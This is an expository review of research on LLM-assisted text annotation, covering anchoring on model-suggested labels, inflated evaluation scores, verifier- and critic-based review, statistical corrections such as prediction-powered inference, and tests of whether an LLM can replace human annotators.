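In many annotation tools, a model proposes a label and a person approves or changes it, a practice Liu and colleagues avoided. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how this affects the labels. They preregistered the experiment, recording their predictions before collecting data, and gathered more than 7,000 annotations from 410 people.

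The texts were excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts from small-group discussions in New York about COVID-19, the help people had received, and how they had decided about vaccination. Community workers drew up 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" for outside influences on a decision and "Mistrust or Skepticism" for doubts about the vaccine. An excerpt could have several labels or none. A second set had 41 labels and 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston.

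Five crowdworkers labelled each New York excerpt without help. Workers in three other groups also saw GPT-4's labels. One group saw them in a line of text that began "Suggested tags:". Another saw the same line with "from AI" added. The third saw them already highlighted among the options. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the plain-text version with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and then with GPT-4 on the Boston excerpts.

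The researchers had predicted that suggestions would make people faster. Workers without suggestions took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt, and those with GPT-4's suggestions took between 66 and 79. The assisted workers also had to rate the suggestions each time, which may explain part of the increase. So the suggestions saved no time here, but the experiment doesn't show that they slow people down.

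Workers did feel better about the job. In all the New York groups with suggestions, they gave higher ratings to their understanding of the task, their confidence in their answers and their grasp of the community's concerns. The effects were small to medium. (In Boston most of these ratings also rose, though the paper contradicts itself on whether confidence did.)

Schroeder and colleagues also checked whether workers were paying attention by mixing in questions with fairly obvious answers, which at least 13 of 15 people had agreed on in a pilot. Workers failed 11.6% of these questions, with no significant difference between the New York groups. This is only mildly reassuring, because the questions could identify workers who weren't reading but not those who read carefully and followed GPT-4 whenever the answer was unclear.

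### How far the labels moved

To see how often people ended up with GPT-4's labels, Schroeder and colleagues calculated an overlap for each excerpt:

overlap = |A ∩ H| / |A|

A is the set of labels that GPT-4 gave the excerpt, and H is the set that enough of the five workers gave it. The overlap is the share of GPT-4's labels that are also in H. The table gives the averages for the New York excerpts.

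| Workers who had to choose a label | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions. Highlighting them in advance had the strongest effect on unanimous choices, at 38%. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did little to reduce their influence, since the majority overlap was above 80% in every version. Llama's suggestions had somewhat less influence, with overlaps of 65%, 53% and 30%.

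This is consistent with anchoring, in which a suggestion people see first influences their later judgment. Anchoring is most worrying when the suggestion is plausible and the right answer is unclear. Choi, Akter and colleagues reported a similar result in 2024 for an earlier stage of text analysis, drawing up the list of topics. According to Schroeder and colleagues' summary of that work, analysts who saw an LLM's topics produced different lists from analysts who did not.

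Majority voting protects against individual mistakes best when voters make them independently. The five workers here never saw each other's answers, but they had all seen the same suggestion, so if it misled one of them, it was likely to mislead others in the same direction. High agreement among assisted workers is therefore poor evidence that their labels are reliable, because Krippendorff's alpha would rise even if they were all copying the same mistake.

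Changing the labels can change a study's findings. One of the New York labels, "Basing decisions on data", is for excerpts in which people give research or evidence as a reason for their choice about vaccination. Without suggestions, the majority gave it to 4 excerpts, making it the rarest of the three personal motivations. With GPT-4's suggestions in plain text, the majority gave it to 19, and it tied for second with "Getting back to normal". A health department that read the first set of labels would conclude that hardly anybody had mentioned evidence, but after reading the second set it might decide to publish more statistics.

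### How a model's score goes up

Anchoring also causes a problem when researchers use such labels to test a model. Suppose GPT-4 labels the excerpts and five workers see its labels before choosing their own. If the researchers take the majority choice as the gold label and score GPT-4's original labels against it, the score can be too high because those labels influenced the workers' choices.

Schroeder and colleagues measured the effect with F1, a score from 0 to 1. In its simplest form, for one label, it is

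F1 = 2m / (g + k)

where g is the number of excerpts to which GPT-4 gave the label, k is the number that have it in the answer key, and m is the number on which both agree.

In an invented example, GPT-4 gives a label to 20 excerpts. Unassisted workers give it to 10, of which 5 are also on GPT-4's list, so GPT-4's F1 against the workers' labels is 10/30, or 0.33. Other workers, who see GPT-4's labels, keep the original 10 and accept 10 more of GPT-4's suggestions. Scored against these 20 excerpts, 15 of which are on its list, GPT-4 has an F1 of 30/40, or 0.75, even though its own labels are the same as before.

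In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 New York labels was .47 when scored against the majority labels of people who worked unassisted, and .79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's average likewise rose from .44 to .79. GPT-4's largest gain was from .20 to .76, on a label for health education by community organisations. Its score on a label for talk about life after the pandemic stayed at .81.

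Schroeder and colleagues agree that nobody should knowingly test a model on labels it drafted, but they worry that it happens by accident. For example, someone might build a dataset by having people approve GPT-4's labels, describe it as human-reviewed, and later use it to test GPT-4. Testing a different model may not fully avoid the problem. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other at an F1 of .62, better than either agreed with unassisted workers, so labels that shift towards one model's answers will probably raise the other's score too.

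### Perhaps the model was right

However, an unassisted worker had to compare a rambling piece of speech with 20 labels in under a minute, and may have overlooked some. If GPT-4 suggested labels that the worker would have accepted on reflection, the assisted labels are better, and .79 is closer to the truth than .47.

There is some evidence that people do overlook labels. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) re-examined labels that language experts had given to short texts for the language-learning company Duolingo. The labels describe who could plausibly be speaking, for example an adult, a parent or a vegetarian. Compared with a more careful second round, the labels the experts had applied were nearly always right, but for most labels the experts had missed many cases, often about half. One missed case was an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which a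 model correctly marked as something a vegetarian might say.

The true rate of misses was probably lower, because Gao and colleagues had deliberately picked many texts on which the experts and a model disagreed, and had revised the labelling rules in between. Even so, it is plausible that people working through a long list of checkboxes leave too many of them empty.

The results of the New York experiment fit both this explanation and anchoring, because both predict that people will choose more of GPT-4's labels after seeing them. No expert labelled the excerpts, so there was no independent answer key to check the workers' choices against. The workers also never saw suggestions that the researchers knew to be wrong. Including some would have been the most direct test, since people who accept labels on reflection should reject a bad one, while people who are anchored will often accept it.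 Studies of overreliance, which means accepting a model's wrong answers, usually depend on such known errors.

Some of these labels may have no single right answer. Two careful people can disagree about whether a remark about a cousin's bad reaction to a vaccine counts as basing a decision on data. In such cases, the suggestion replaces a range of defensible readings with GPT-4's reading rather than correcting a mistake.

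The experiment shows that the suggestions changed the labels a lot, with two different models, so the score of .79 is useless as evidence that GPT-4 labels well. Experts could check whether GPT-4 was right by labeling the excerpts without seeing its suggestions.

The size of the effect may differ in other settings. The participants were crowdworkers with no special knowledge of the community, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would reject more suggestions. Both models are also old. Newer ones probably make better suggestions, so people who accept all of them will be right more often, but those people would not necessarily notice the remaining mistakes.

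### A smaller test with a different result

Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, made a similar comparison on a much smaller scale and drew the opposite practical conclusion. They used the LLM DeepSeek-V3 to label Polish texts for 24 qualities, mostly emotions and tone, such as "joyful", "ironic" or "offensive". Two annotators then checked the labels for 40 texts and corrected those they disagreed with. The annotators' agreement with each other and with the model was between 70% and 80%.

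Next, the annotators labelled texts without seeing the model's answers. This took about 50% longer, and agreement fell only slightly. Langner and colleagues therefore went back to showing the labels and had the annotators check another 160 texts.

Checking took the Polish annotators a third less time than labelling from scratch, whereas the New York workers saved no time. The tasks differ enough to explain this. The Polish annotators could leave a correct answer as it was, while the New York workers in the plain-text groups had to read the suggestions and then tick the boxes themselves, and all the assisted New York workers also had to answer the extra rating question. The order of the rounds is unlikely to explain the Polish annotators' time saving, because practice should have made the second, blind round faster.

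The small drop in agreement is some evidence that anchoring was weak in this task, but it comes from two people, and Langner and colleagues don't report its exact size. The annotators also received no definitions of the 24 labels and were told to go by intuition, which seems to leave plenty of room for a suggestion to influence their choices.

The decision to keep showing the labels affects what the final agreement scores mean. Langner and colleagues report scores of .82 and .80 between the model and each annotator, using a measure with the same formula as F1, and call this strong alignment with human judgment. The score between the two annotators was .79, so each agreed slightly more with the model, whose answers both could see, than with the other annotator. The model may be that good, but the scores would be more convincing if they came from the blind round.

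### Showing the model's answer later

The simplest way to prevent anchoring is to let people answer first. Gao and colleagues did this at Duolingo, citing the risk of anchoring. One trained annotator per language labelled the texts without seeing the model's labels. A senior expert then reviewed some of the disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

This arrangement favors the expert annotator's judgment. The annotator commits to an answer before the model's answer can influence it, and keeps that answer in close cases. The model's disagreements still help the annotator find possible oversights, such as the one in the Italian sentence about vegetarian food.

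But the model also influenced the labels through the labelling rules. Before the second round, Gao and colleagues gave an LLM up to 50 positive and 50 negative examples per language for a label and asked it to describe any patterns. Experts reviewed its observations and turned them into new rules. Even an annotator who had never seen the model's answer for a text was therefore applying rules that the model had helped to suggest. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may bias the dataset towards the distinctions a model would make.

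They did not test whether revealing the model's labels later reduced anchoring, which would require a second group of annotators who saw the labels from the start. The first answer is probably safe from anchoring, because the annotator hasn't seen the model's label yet. It is unclear how the model's answer affects the expert, who sees it when deciding whether to overrule a colleague.

### Showing two answers that conflict

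Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, proposes giving people two model answers instead of one. The task was to transcribe French medical directories from 1887 to 1906, which list each doctor's name, address and consulting hours. Two models from different companies read the same page. If they agree on an entry, the system accepts it without a person, and if they differ, a reviewer sees both versions beside the image of the page. A second pair of models and a second reviewer do the same work separately, and a final reviewer settles any differences between the two results. (Which machine answers deserve a person's attention is a question of its own.)

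Yi argues that showing reviewers two conflicting answers reduces anchoring, because they have to choose between the answers and can't just approve one. This is plausible, since reviewers can at least see from the conflict that something is wrong. But Yi did not compare this method with showing a single answer, so the effect on anchoring is still a conjecture.

On the one page that Yi examined in detail, the four models had word error rates between 4.4% and 14.1%. The system's final transcription had an error rate of 0.3%, with two errors remaining.

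One was the name Douvillé, whose accent had printed as a faint dot. Both models in one pair read "Douville", so their reviewer saw no conflict and accepted it. The other reviewer had accidentally left the whole entry blank. The first reviewer also did the final review, and accepted "Douville" without noticing the accent.

The other error was in a name hyphenated across two lines, which the answer key gives as "Taibout". In one pair, both models read "Taitbout", and the system accepted it automatically. In the other pair, one model read "Taitbout" and the other "Taihout". The method is designed to show such conflicts to the reviewer, who chose "Taitbout", but both options counted as wrong.

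Yi calls such errors unavoidable, arguing that anyone reading such poor print would probably make the same mistake. But the two people who transcribed this page for the answer key, without a model's help, ended up with the right spelling of both names. The reviewers might have done so too if they hadn't first seen the models' readings. Two names on one page are weak evidence, but they suggest that two wrong readings can mislead a reviewer as easily as one can.

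### Hiding which answer is the model's

Someone comparing a colleague's label with a model's might trust the model too much or side with the colleague out of loyalty. Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026), in *When Hate Meets Facts*, tried to prevent both biases. They had 1,615 claims from messages on a white supremacist forum, some hateful and some not, and wanted to know which were worth fact-checking. The possible labels were a factual claim that matters to the public, a factual claim that doesn't, and a statement with no factual claim.

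A human expert and the open model OLMo2-32B each labelled all the claims separately. If they agreed on a label, it was final. Otherwise, a second expert acted as judge and saw both labels in random order, without knowing which was the model's. The judge could pick either one or the remaining label.

The judge had to decide 754 claims, nearly half of the total. The judge chose the human's label in 589 cases (78%), the model's in 138 (18%), and neither in the other 27, so this judge wasn't deferring to the model. But the experiment had no judge who knew the source of each label for comparison, so it can't show how much the blinding mattered. OLMo2 agreed only moderately with the first expert, and many of its labels may have been easy to reject whatever their source.

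Ocampo and colleagues went further than Gao and Yi in testing the result. They compared the final labels with a version made entirely by people, in which three experts labelled every claim and a fourth decided when all three differed. Cohen's kappa between the two versions was 0.80, and the researchers conclude that their method saves work without lowering quality.

The two versions are not fully independent, because the first expert's labels went into both. In the version with the model, that expert's label stood whenever the model agreed (861 claims) or the judge sided with the expert (589), which covers 1,450 of 1,615 claims, or 90%. In the all-human version, the same labels supplied one of the three votes. Any two of the three experts agreed at a kappa between 0.49 and 0.63, so a good part of the 0.80 probably comes from the first expert's labels being in both versions.

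The same count does show that people made most of the decisions. The model's label replaced the first expert's in fewer than one case in ten, and only after another person had chosen it without knowing its source. However, an expert still has to label every claim from scratch. The method needed about one and a half rounds of human labelling, compared with a little over three for the all-human version, and the reduction comes from replacing the second and third annotators.

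## Choosing which machine labels a person checks

People could save much more time than in the hate-speech study by reading only the items a model probably got wrong, but that requires a way to find those items without reading everything.

*Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes Lapras, a system that selects which LLM labels people check. An LLM labels every item and writes an explanation for each label. A second model, the verifier, then scores how likely each label is to be correct. People relabel the items with the lowest scores, and the other items keep the LLM's labels.

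### How the verifier finds doubtful labels

The usual way to find doubtful labels is to pick the ones to which the LLM gave the lowest probability. This misses wrong labels to which it gave a high probability. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their verifier on 150 features of each item. Seventy describe the input, for example how readable it is, and seven describe the label, including its probability. The other 73 describe the explanation, for example whether a reader could work out the label from the explanation alone.

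Megagon Labs, which developed Lapras, reports that the verifier identified wrong labels better than a baseline that used only the LLM's probabilities. The lab tested this on the 100, 200 and 300 labels with the lowest scores.

Even unfaithful explanations can help the verifier, for example if the LLM tends to write more vaguely when its label is wrong. But the verifier needs correct labels to learn from, so people still have to label some examples before the system can reduce their labelling work.

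### What happened when people saw the LLM's label

Wang and colleagues also tested what people should see when they relabel an item. Crowdworkers saw the item alone, with the LLM's label, or with both the label and the explanation. The items were SNLI pairs and texts for stance detection, the task of deciding what position a text takes on an issue.

Workers were most accurate on SNLI when they saw both the label and the explanation, but what they saw made no statistically significant difference on stance detection.

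The effect of this help depended on whether the LLM was right. When it was right, workers were more accurate the more help they had. When it was wrong, workers who saw its label were less accurate than those who saw only the item, and adding the explanation made no further difference. Unlike the New York experiment on suggested labels, this one had known wrong answers, and it shows that anchoring can reduce accuracy.

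This is awkward for Lapras, because the verifier deliberately sends people the labels that are most likely to be wrong. Suppose that seeing a correct label raises a worker's accuracy by 10 percentage points and seeing a wrong one lowers it by 15 (both numbers are invented). If a share *p* of the labels sent for review is correct, showing them helps only if

10*p* > 15(1 − *p*)

which means that more than 60% of them must be correct. The better the verifier, the fewer correct labels it sends, and with a perfect verifier every label on the screen would be wrong. An overall gain on SNLI is therefore a poor reason to show labels in the relabelling step. It would be safer to hide them there, at least until the worker has answered.

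Megagon Labs also built MEGAnno+, an annotation tool that runs the labelling jobs and lets people confirm or correct the results. The lab notes that without help choosing which labels to verify, users have to go through all of them. MEGAnno+ lets users explore the labels and pick which to check, so their choice depends on what they think to look for.

### A second LLM as critic

Researchers can ask another LLM to find the errors instead of training a verifier. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one model labeled the data and a "criticizer" estimated the probability that each label was wrong. People then reviewed as many suspicious labels as the budget allowed.

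They measured the benefit as the share of the possible improvement that the review achieved:

gain = (accuracy after review − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

For example, suppose a model labels 10,000 items and gets 1,500 wrong, for an accuracy of 85%, and people can review 1,000 of the labels. A random 1,000 would contain about 150 errors. Correcting them would remove a tenth of the model's errors, a gain of 0.1, and raise accuracy to 86.5%. If the critic picks 1,000 labels that contain 600 errors, correcting those would raise accuracy to 91%, a gain of 0.4.

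Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o to label six datasets, including two text datasets, one about emotions and one about irony. The best critic was usually a different model, although GPT-4o was nearly as good at criticising its own labels on most datasets. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped critics more consistently than it helped labellers.

Their main result is that, on most datasets, models trained on the method's labels performed within 2% of models trained on fully human-annotated data, while the method saved up to 90% of the human annotation cost. This doesn't mean that 98% of the labels were correct, since a model can learn a task well from data with quite a few mistakes, especially if the training method allows for them.

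Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI Annotation Orchestration*, used models instead of a person to check the labels. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet first labelled 1,881 messages by online maths tutors with categories such as prompting or giving an explanation. A model then reviewed each label and kept or changed it. The reviewer was sometimes the model that had chosen the label and sometimes one of the other two.

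Agreement with the reference labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose by 58% overall. It nearly doubled when models checked their own labels and rose by an average of 37% when they checked each other's. These increases are relative, so a rise in kappa from 0.30 to 0.41 counts as 37%. Some pairs of models did better than self-checking, while others made the labels worse.

Ahtisham and colleagues attribute the mixed results to some models being stricter critics than others. This may also explain why Lin and colleagues usually found that a different model was the best critic, while self-checking did better here. An overly strict critic will replace many good labels if it can change them itself, but it does little harm if it only decides the order in which people review them.

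However, the reference labels make these gains hard to trust. One researcher and Gemini 2.5 Flash each labelled all the messages, and the labels they agreed on became final without another check. They disagreed on 501 messages, and a reviewer who didn't know which label was whose chose Gemini's for 53% of them. Gemini's labels therefore match about 88% of the reference labels, slightly more than the researcher's do. The study then tested the same model as a labeller and checker, scoring it against these reference labels. *Modernizing Ground Truth*, a position paper by Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), warns of "circular validation" when LLMs act as annotators and judges. Two of its authors also worked on the tutoring study.

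### When the item itself is unclear

A label can get a low score because the model made a mistake or because the item has several defensible readings. In the second case, a person who relabels the item may not be correcting a mistake.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to separate errors caused by the task from errors caused by the model for labels on an ordered scale, such as low, medium and high. Two new annotators label a small sample under the same instructions as the model. If people are one step away from the reference label on 20% of items and the model is on 30%, the method attributes 20/(20 + 30), or two fifths, of the model's one-step errors to the task. This is only a rough guide, since the method would attribute half of the errors to the model even if it erred exactly as often as people. But it gives researchers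 an idea of how much a better model could help.

Correcting one label also doesn't correct the labels of similar items that nobody reviews. In CALICO, a system by Yuan, Gu and colleagues (2026), experts can instead correct the prompt, which then applies to every item. They either comment on the model's labels and approve changes to the prompt, or supply labelled examples that a program uses to improve it.

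Yuan and colleagues tested the version with labelled examples on conversations with AI companions. Two trained experts had labelled how intimate the users' messages were and agreed on only 34.8% of them. A prompt based on the first expert's labels matched that expert on 75% of new messages and the second expert on 41%. A prompt based on the second expert's labels matched that expert on 71% and the first on 51%. The test had only 35 messages, but the differences are large. Correcting the prompt gives an expert much more influence than correcting labels one at a time, and it applies that expert's personal reading to the whole dataset.

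### Errors that nobody sees

In the invented example with 1,500 errors, the critic worked well and people corrected 600 of them, but the other 900 are still among the 9,000 labels that nobody reviewed. Lapras has the same weakness. If the LLM gives a wrong label a high probability and a fluent explanation, and the verifier scores the explanation highly, no person will check that label.

Using two models helps only if they make different mistakes. In one case, both models missed the accent in "Douvillé". Models can also share a misunderstanding that affects hundreds of items, such as mistaking a group's slang for hostility.

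People can't tell from the reviewed labels how many errors remain, because the critic chose those labels for looking bad. In the example, 60% of them were wrong, compared with 10% of the rest. To estimate that second rate, someone has to check labels that look fine.

Lin and colleagues describe several ways to choose labels for review. One is to set a threshold, so that people review every label whose estimated error probability is above it and none below it. Another is to make the chance of review proportional to that probability, so a label with a 2% estimate is a twentieth as likely to be reviewed as one with a 40% estimate. They found that the choice made little difference to how efficiently people corrected labels. However, it matters a great deal for estimating the errors that remain, because a threshold leaves no chance of reviewing wrong labels whose estimates fall below it.

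### Correcting the total with a random sample

Researchers often don't need every label to be right, for example when they only want to know what share of posts are hostile or whether one newspaper is more critical than another. They can then have people label a random sample, use it to measure the model's average error, and subtract that error from the result.

Angelopoulos and colleagues named this approach prediction-powered inference in 2023. Its basic estimate of an average is

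estimate = (1/N) Σ mᵢ + (1/n) Σ (hⱼ − mⱼ)

The first sum covers all N texts, and mᵢ is 1 if the model marks text i and 0 if it doesn't. The second sum covers the n texts in the random sample, where hⱼ is the human label. So the estimate is the model's average label over all N texts plus the average difference between the human and model labels in the sample.

Suppose a model marks 30% of 10,000 texts as hostile. On a random 500, it marks 32% and people mark 26%. The model marks six percentage points too many on the sample, so the corrected estimate is

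30% + (26% − 32%) = 24%

The human labels alone gave an estimate of 26%. The corrected estimate is lower because the sample, by chance, had a slightly higher share of texts that the model marks than the full collection.

How much this helps depends on how often people and the model disagree about individual texts. If the model alone marked 35 texts in the sample and people alone marked 5, the 95% confidence interval around the corrected estimate would be about ±2.5 points, compared with ±3.8 for the human labels alone. People would have to label more than 1,000 texts to get the same precision without the model. But if the model alone marked 95 texts and people alone marked 65, the averages would be the same and the interval would widen to about ±5 points, so it would be better to ignore the model.

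People read only 5% of the texts here, but their judgments determine how the model's labels are corrected. If the model marked an extra 10% of the texts, spread evenly across the collection, the correction would remove that 10%.

### Choosing the sample more cleverly

People who check a random sample of machine labels spend much of their time on easy texts. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) introduces confidence-driven inference, a method that gives people more of the difficult texts without distorting the overall estimate.

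An LLM labels each text, then answers a second question with its estimate of the probability that the label is correct. As human labels come in, a small program learns how this estimate relates to the LLM's actual errors. The program then gives texts with a higher expected error a higher chance of going to a person.

Taken alone, this would make the LLM look worse than it is, because the sample would contain too many errors. Gligorić and colleagues therefore divide each human correction by the text's chance of selection. For an average, the estimate is

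estimate = (1/N) Σ [ λmᵢ + (hᵢ − λmᵢ) ξᵢ/πᵢ ]

Here πᵢ is the chance that a person labels text i, and ξᵢ is 1 if a person does and 0 otherwise. A correction counts five times if the text had a 20% chance of selection, and fifty times if it had a 2% chance, because it then stands for about fifty such texts, most of which nobody checked. The total therefore still accounts for errors the LLM made confidently. As long as every text has some chance of selection, the estimate is right on average, however bad the LLM's labels or confidence scores are.

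The number λ sets how much the estimate relies on the LLM's labels, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). When λ is 1 and every text has the same chance of being selected, the method is practically the basic one above. Gligorić and colleagues choose the λ that gives the smallest expected error, so adding poor LLM labels shouldn't make the estimate worse, though badly chosen selection chances still can.

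They tested the method with GPT-4o on texts that people had already labelled, revealing about 500 of the human labels in each of 100 trials. The table shows how many extra human labels the LLM was worth, as a percentage of those 500. A 90% confidence interval should contain the value calculated from all the human labels about 90% of the time, and the last column shows how often an interval based only on GPT-4o's labels did.

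| What they estimated | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, basic method | GPT-4o alone: interval correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | +30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and "us" on politeness | +319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between words like "proven" and agreement that global warming is serious | +103% | +14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning news texts | +30% | +21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning news texts | +64% | +61% | 90% |

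The basic method lost precision on both politeness questions, which can happen when people and the model often disagree. Confidence-driven inference gained precision on all five questions, and its intervals were correct at least 91% of the time.

The global warming result is the most worrying for anyone who relies on agreement scores, because GPT-4o agreed with people better there than on the other tasks (a kappa of 0.57), yet its labels gave the wrong direction for the effect. Headlines with words like "proven" or "expert" were more likely than others to be labeled as agreeing that global warming is serious when GPT-4o did the labeling, but less likely when people did. An LLM can label most headlines correctly and still get a comparison wrong if its errors are more common in one group than in the other.

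The guarantee covers random error in the sample but not errors in the human labels, which the method treats as correct. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable annotators can disagree. They also assume that the texts represent what the researcher wants to study and that people can label any text the method selects.

### How the choice of model can change a finding

When a researcher uses an LLM without such a correction, the findings can depend on the choice of model and prompt. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets and drew up 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One hypothesis was that British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

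They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and then with labels from 18 models, using five to seven prompts per task. They counted an LLM-based conclusion as wrong if the LLM labels showed a significant difference that the human labels didn't, failed to show one that the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels show a real difference and hypotheses where they don't. A researcher who always reported "no difference" would also be wrong 50% of the time on this measure, so the smallest models were useless for testing these hypotheses.

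A researcher who wants a particular result can usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. When the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4% of hypotheses. When the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. If the researcher reported only the combination that worked, readers couldn't tell from the paper that others had been tried.

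Careful prompting offers little protection. The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors, compared with 8% for the model's labelling performance and 21% for the task. No type of prompt was reliably safer, but a different wording could still change the result for a particular hypothesis, which is consistent with the results on deliberate manipulation.

Errors were most common, at nearly 70%, when the result from the human labels was close to the threshold for significance. The LLM doesn't cause all of these errors, because a second set of human-labelled texts might also give a result on the other side of the threshold. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that their human-based results are estimates. Still, the 31% is too high to dismiss as borderline cases, especially as the researchers had removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed.

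They also tested ways to use a limited number of human labels. False positives fell to around 10% with 100 human labels and no LLM, compared with 30% to 40% when human and LLM labels were mixed without a correction. The human-only figure is less impressive than it looks because a sample of 100 is too small to detect most differences, real or not. Even with 1,000 human labels, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20%.

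Statistical corrections, including confidence-driven inference, brought false positives down to the intended level but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Gligorić and colleagues report gains from confidence-driven inference, but they compared it with using the human labels alone. Researchers who use uncorrected LLM labels detect more effects partly because they treat thousands of doubtful labels as certain. Once a correction accounts for that doubt, a small human sample often can't support a firm conclusion either way. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

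### The individual text

None of these corrections changes the label on a text that nobody reads. In the example with 10,000 texts, the model marked 160 texts in the sample as hostile, and people disagreed on 35 of them, or 22%. At that rate, people would judge about 650 of the 3,000 texts it marked in the full collection as not hostile. The corrected estimate of 24% accounts for these texts but doesn't identify them.

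An accurate total is enough for a researcher who wants to know how hostile a forum is. But if the forum deletes every marked post, about 650 people lose posts that a human reader would have left up. The forum would need to have a person read each marked post before deleting it, or at least let users appeal to someone who can restore it.

When people can check only a fixed number of labels, they have to choose between these aims. Checking 500 random texts corrects the labels of 40 and leaves more than 700 others wrong. Checking the 500 most suspicious texts instead would probably correct many more, but the forum would then have no reliable estimate of how many errors were left.

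## When a model stands in for human annotators

In the forum example, people still read 500 of the 10,000 texts, but many researchers would like an LLM to do all the labelling. This is called LLM-as-a-judge, a term that usually means having an LLM rate the output of other LLMs but now often covers any labelling or rating that people used to do. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli made an early case for it in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023). ChatGPT did better than crowdworkers on some tasks in 2023, but a researcher with a different task can't conclude from this whether to hire annotators.

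Researchers usually test whether a model can stand in for human annotators by scoring it against the annotators' majority vote. But it is unclear what score is good enough, since individual annotators also differ from the majority. In the WAX task, eight crowdworkers chose which of 16 types of relation linked two associated words, such as "shark" and "sharp". Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the majority on only 39% of the items. But two workers gave the same answer only 33% of the time, so another worker might have matched the majority no more often than the model did.

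### Leaving out one annotator at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with people doing the same job. Their alternative annotator test, or alt-test, needs at least three human annotators and a random sample of items, usually 50 to 100. The researcher leaves out one annotator, checks whether the model or that person agrees more closely with the remaining annotators, and repeats this for each annotator.

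Suppose three people label a restaurant review as positive, positive and negative, and the model labels it positive. If the researcher leaves out the first person, the model and that person each match one of the other two, so they tie. If the researcher leaves out the third person, the model matches both of the others and the third person matches neither, so the model does better.

For item i and left-out annotator j, the score of the model f is

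S(f, i, j) = (other annotators who gave item i the same label as f) / (all other annotators of item i)

and S(hⱼ, i, j) is the same score for annotator j's own label. For numerical ratings, the score is the negative of the root mean squared error, so ratings closer to the others' score higher. For written answers, it is a measure of similarity. The next step is to count items:

aⱼ = share of items where S(f, i, j) ≥ S(hⱼ, i, j)

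bⱼ = share of items where S(hⱼ, i, j) ≥ S(f, i, j)

Ties count towards both shares, so together they usually exceed 100%.

Because a model is much cheaper than a person, Calderon and colleagues allow it to be slightly worse. They set a margin ε and test, for each annotator, whether the data rule out a human lead of ε or more. The null hypothesis is bⱼ − aⱼ ≥ ε, and the test statistic is

tⱼ = (bⱼ − aⱼ − ε) / (sⱼ / √n)

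Here n is the number of items and sⱼ is the standard deviation of the results across items. Each result is 1 if the person did better, −1 if the model did better and 0 for a tie. A strongly negative t counts as a win for the model.

Comparing the model with several people gives it several chances of a lucky win. Calderon and colleagues correct for this with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which keeps the expected share of false wins among all wins at or below 5%. It sorts the p-values for the m annotators from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with

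(i / m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

The comparison with the largest i whose p-value is within its threshold counts as a win, as do all those before it. The winning rate ω is the share of annotators against whom the model wins after this correction. The model passes if ω is at least 0.5.

Calderon and colleagues rank models by a different number, ρ, the average of aⱼ over all annotators. It estimates how often a model does at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator.

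### Three annotators and 100 items

In an invented example, three people and a model label the same 100 items, and the model is compared with each person in turn. In each comparison, the model does better on 15 items, the person does better on 18, and they tie on 67. The model therefore does at least as well as the person on 82% of the items, and the person does at least as well as the model on 85%. The person's rate is 0.03 higher, and the standard deviation of the per-item differences is about 0.577.

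With ε = 0.10,

t = (0.03 − 0.10) / (0.577 / √100) ≈ −1.21

The one-sided p-value is about 0.11, so the model wins against nobody and fails.

With ε = 0.15, t is about −2.08 and p is about 0.02 for each of the three annotators. The thresholds for three annotators are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The third p-value is below its threshold, so all three comparisons count as wins. The winning rate is 1, and the model passes.

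The correction makes this passing result less secure than it looks. If one of the three people had clearly outperformed the model, the threshold for the other two would have been 0.018. Their p-values of 0.02 would have missed it, and the winning rate would have dropped from 1 to 0.

### What the margin decides

Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for trusted experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as students or trained workers, and 0.1 for crowdworkers or anyone whose labels are unreliable. With these values, the model in the example fails if the three annotators are crowdworkers and passes if they are students, even though the labels are the same in both cases.

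A larger margin for experts makes some sense, because replacing them saves more money and they set a higher standard for the model to meet. But tasks that need experts are often those where mistakes do the most damage, which is a reason for a smaller margin. Calderon and colleagues do list the consequences of mistakes among the things a researcher should consider, and they accept any margin the researcher can justify.

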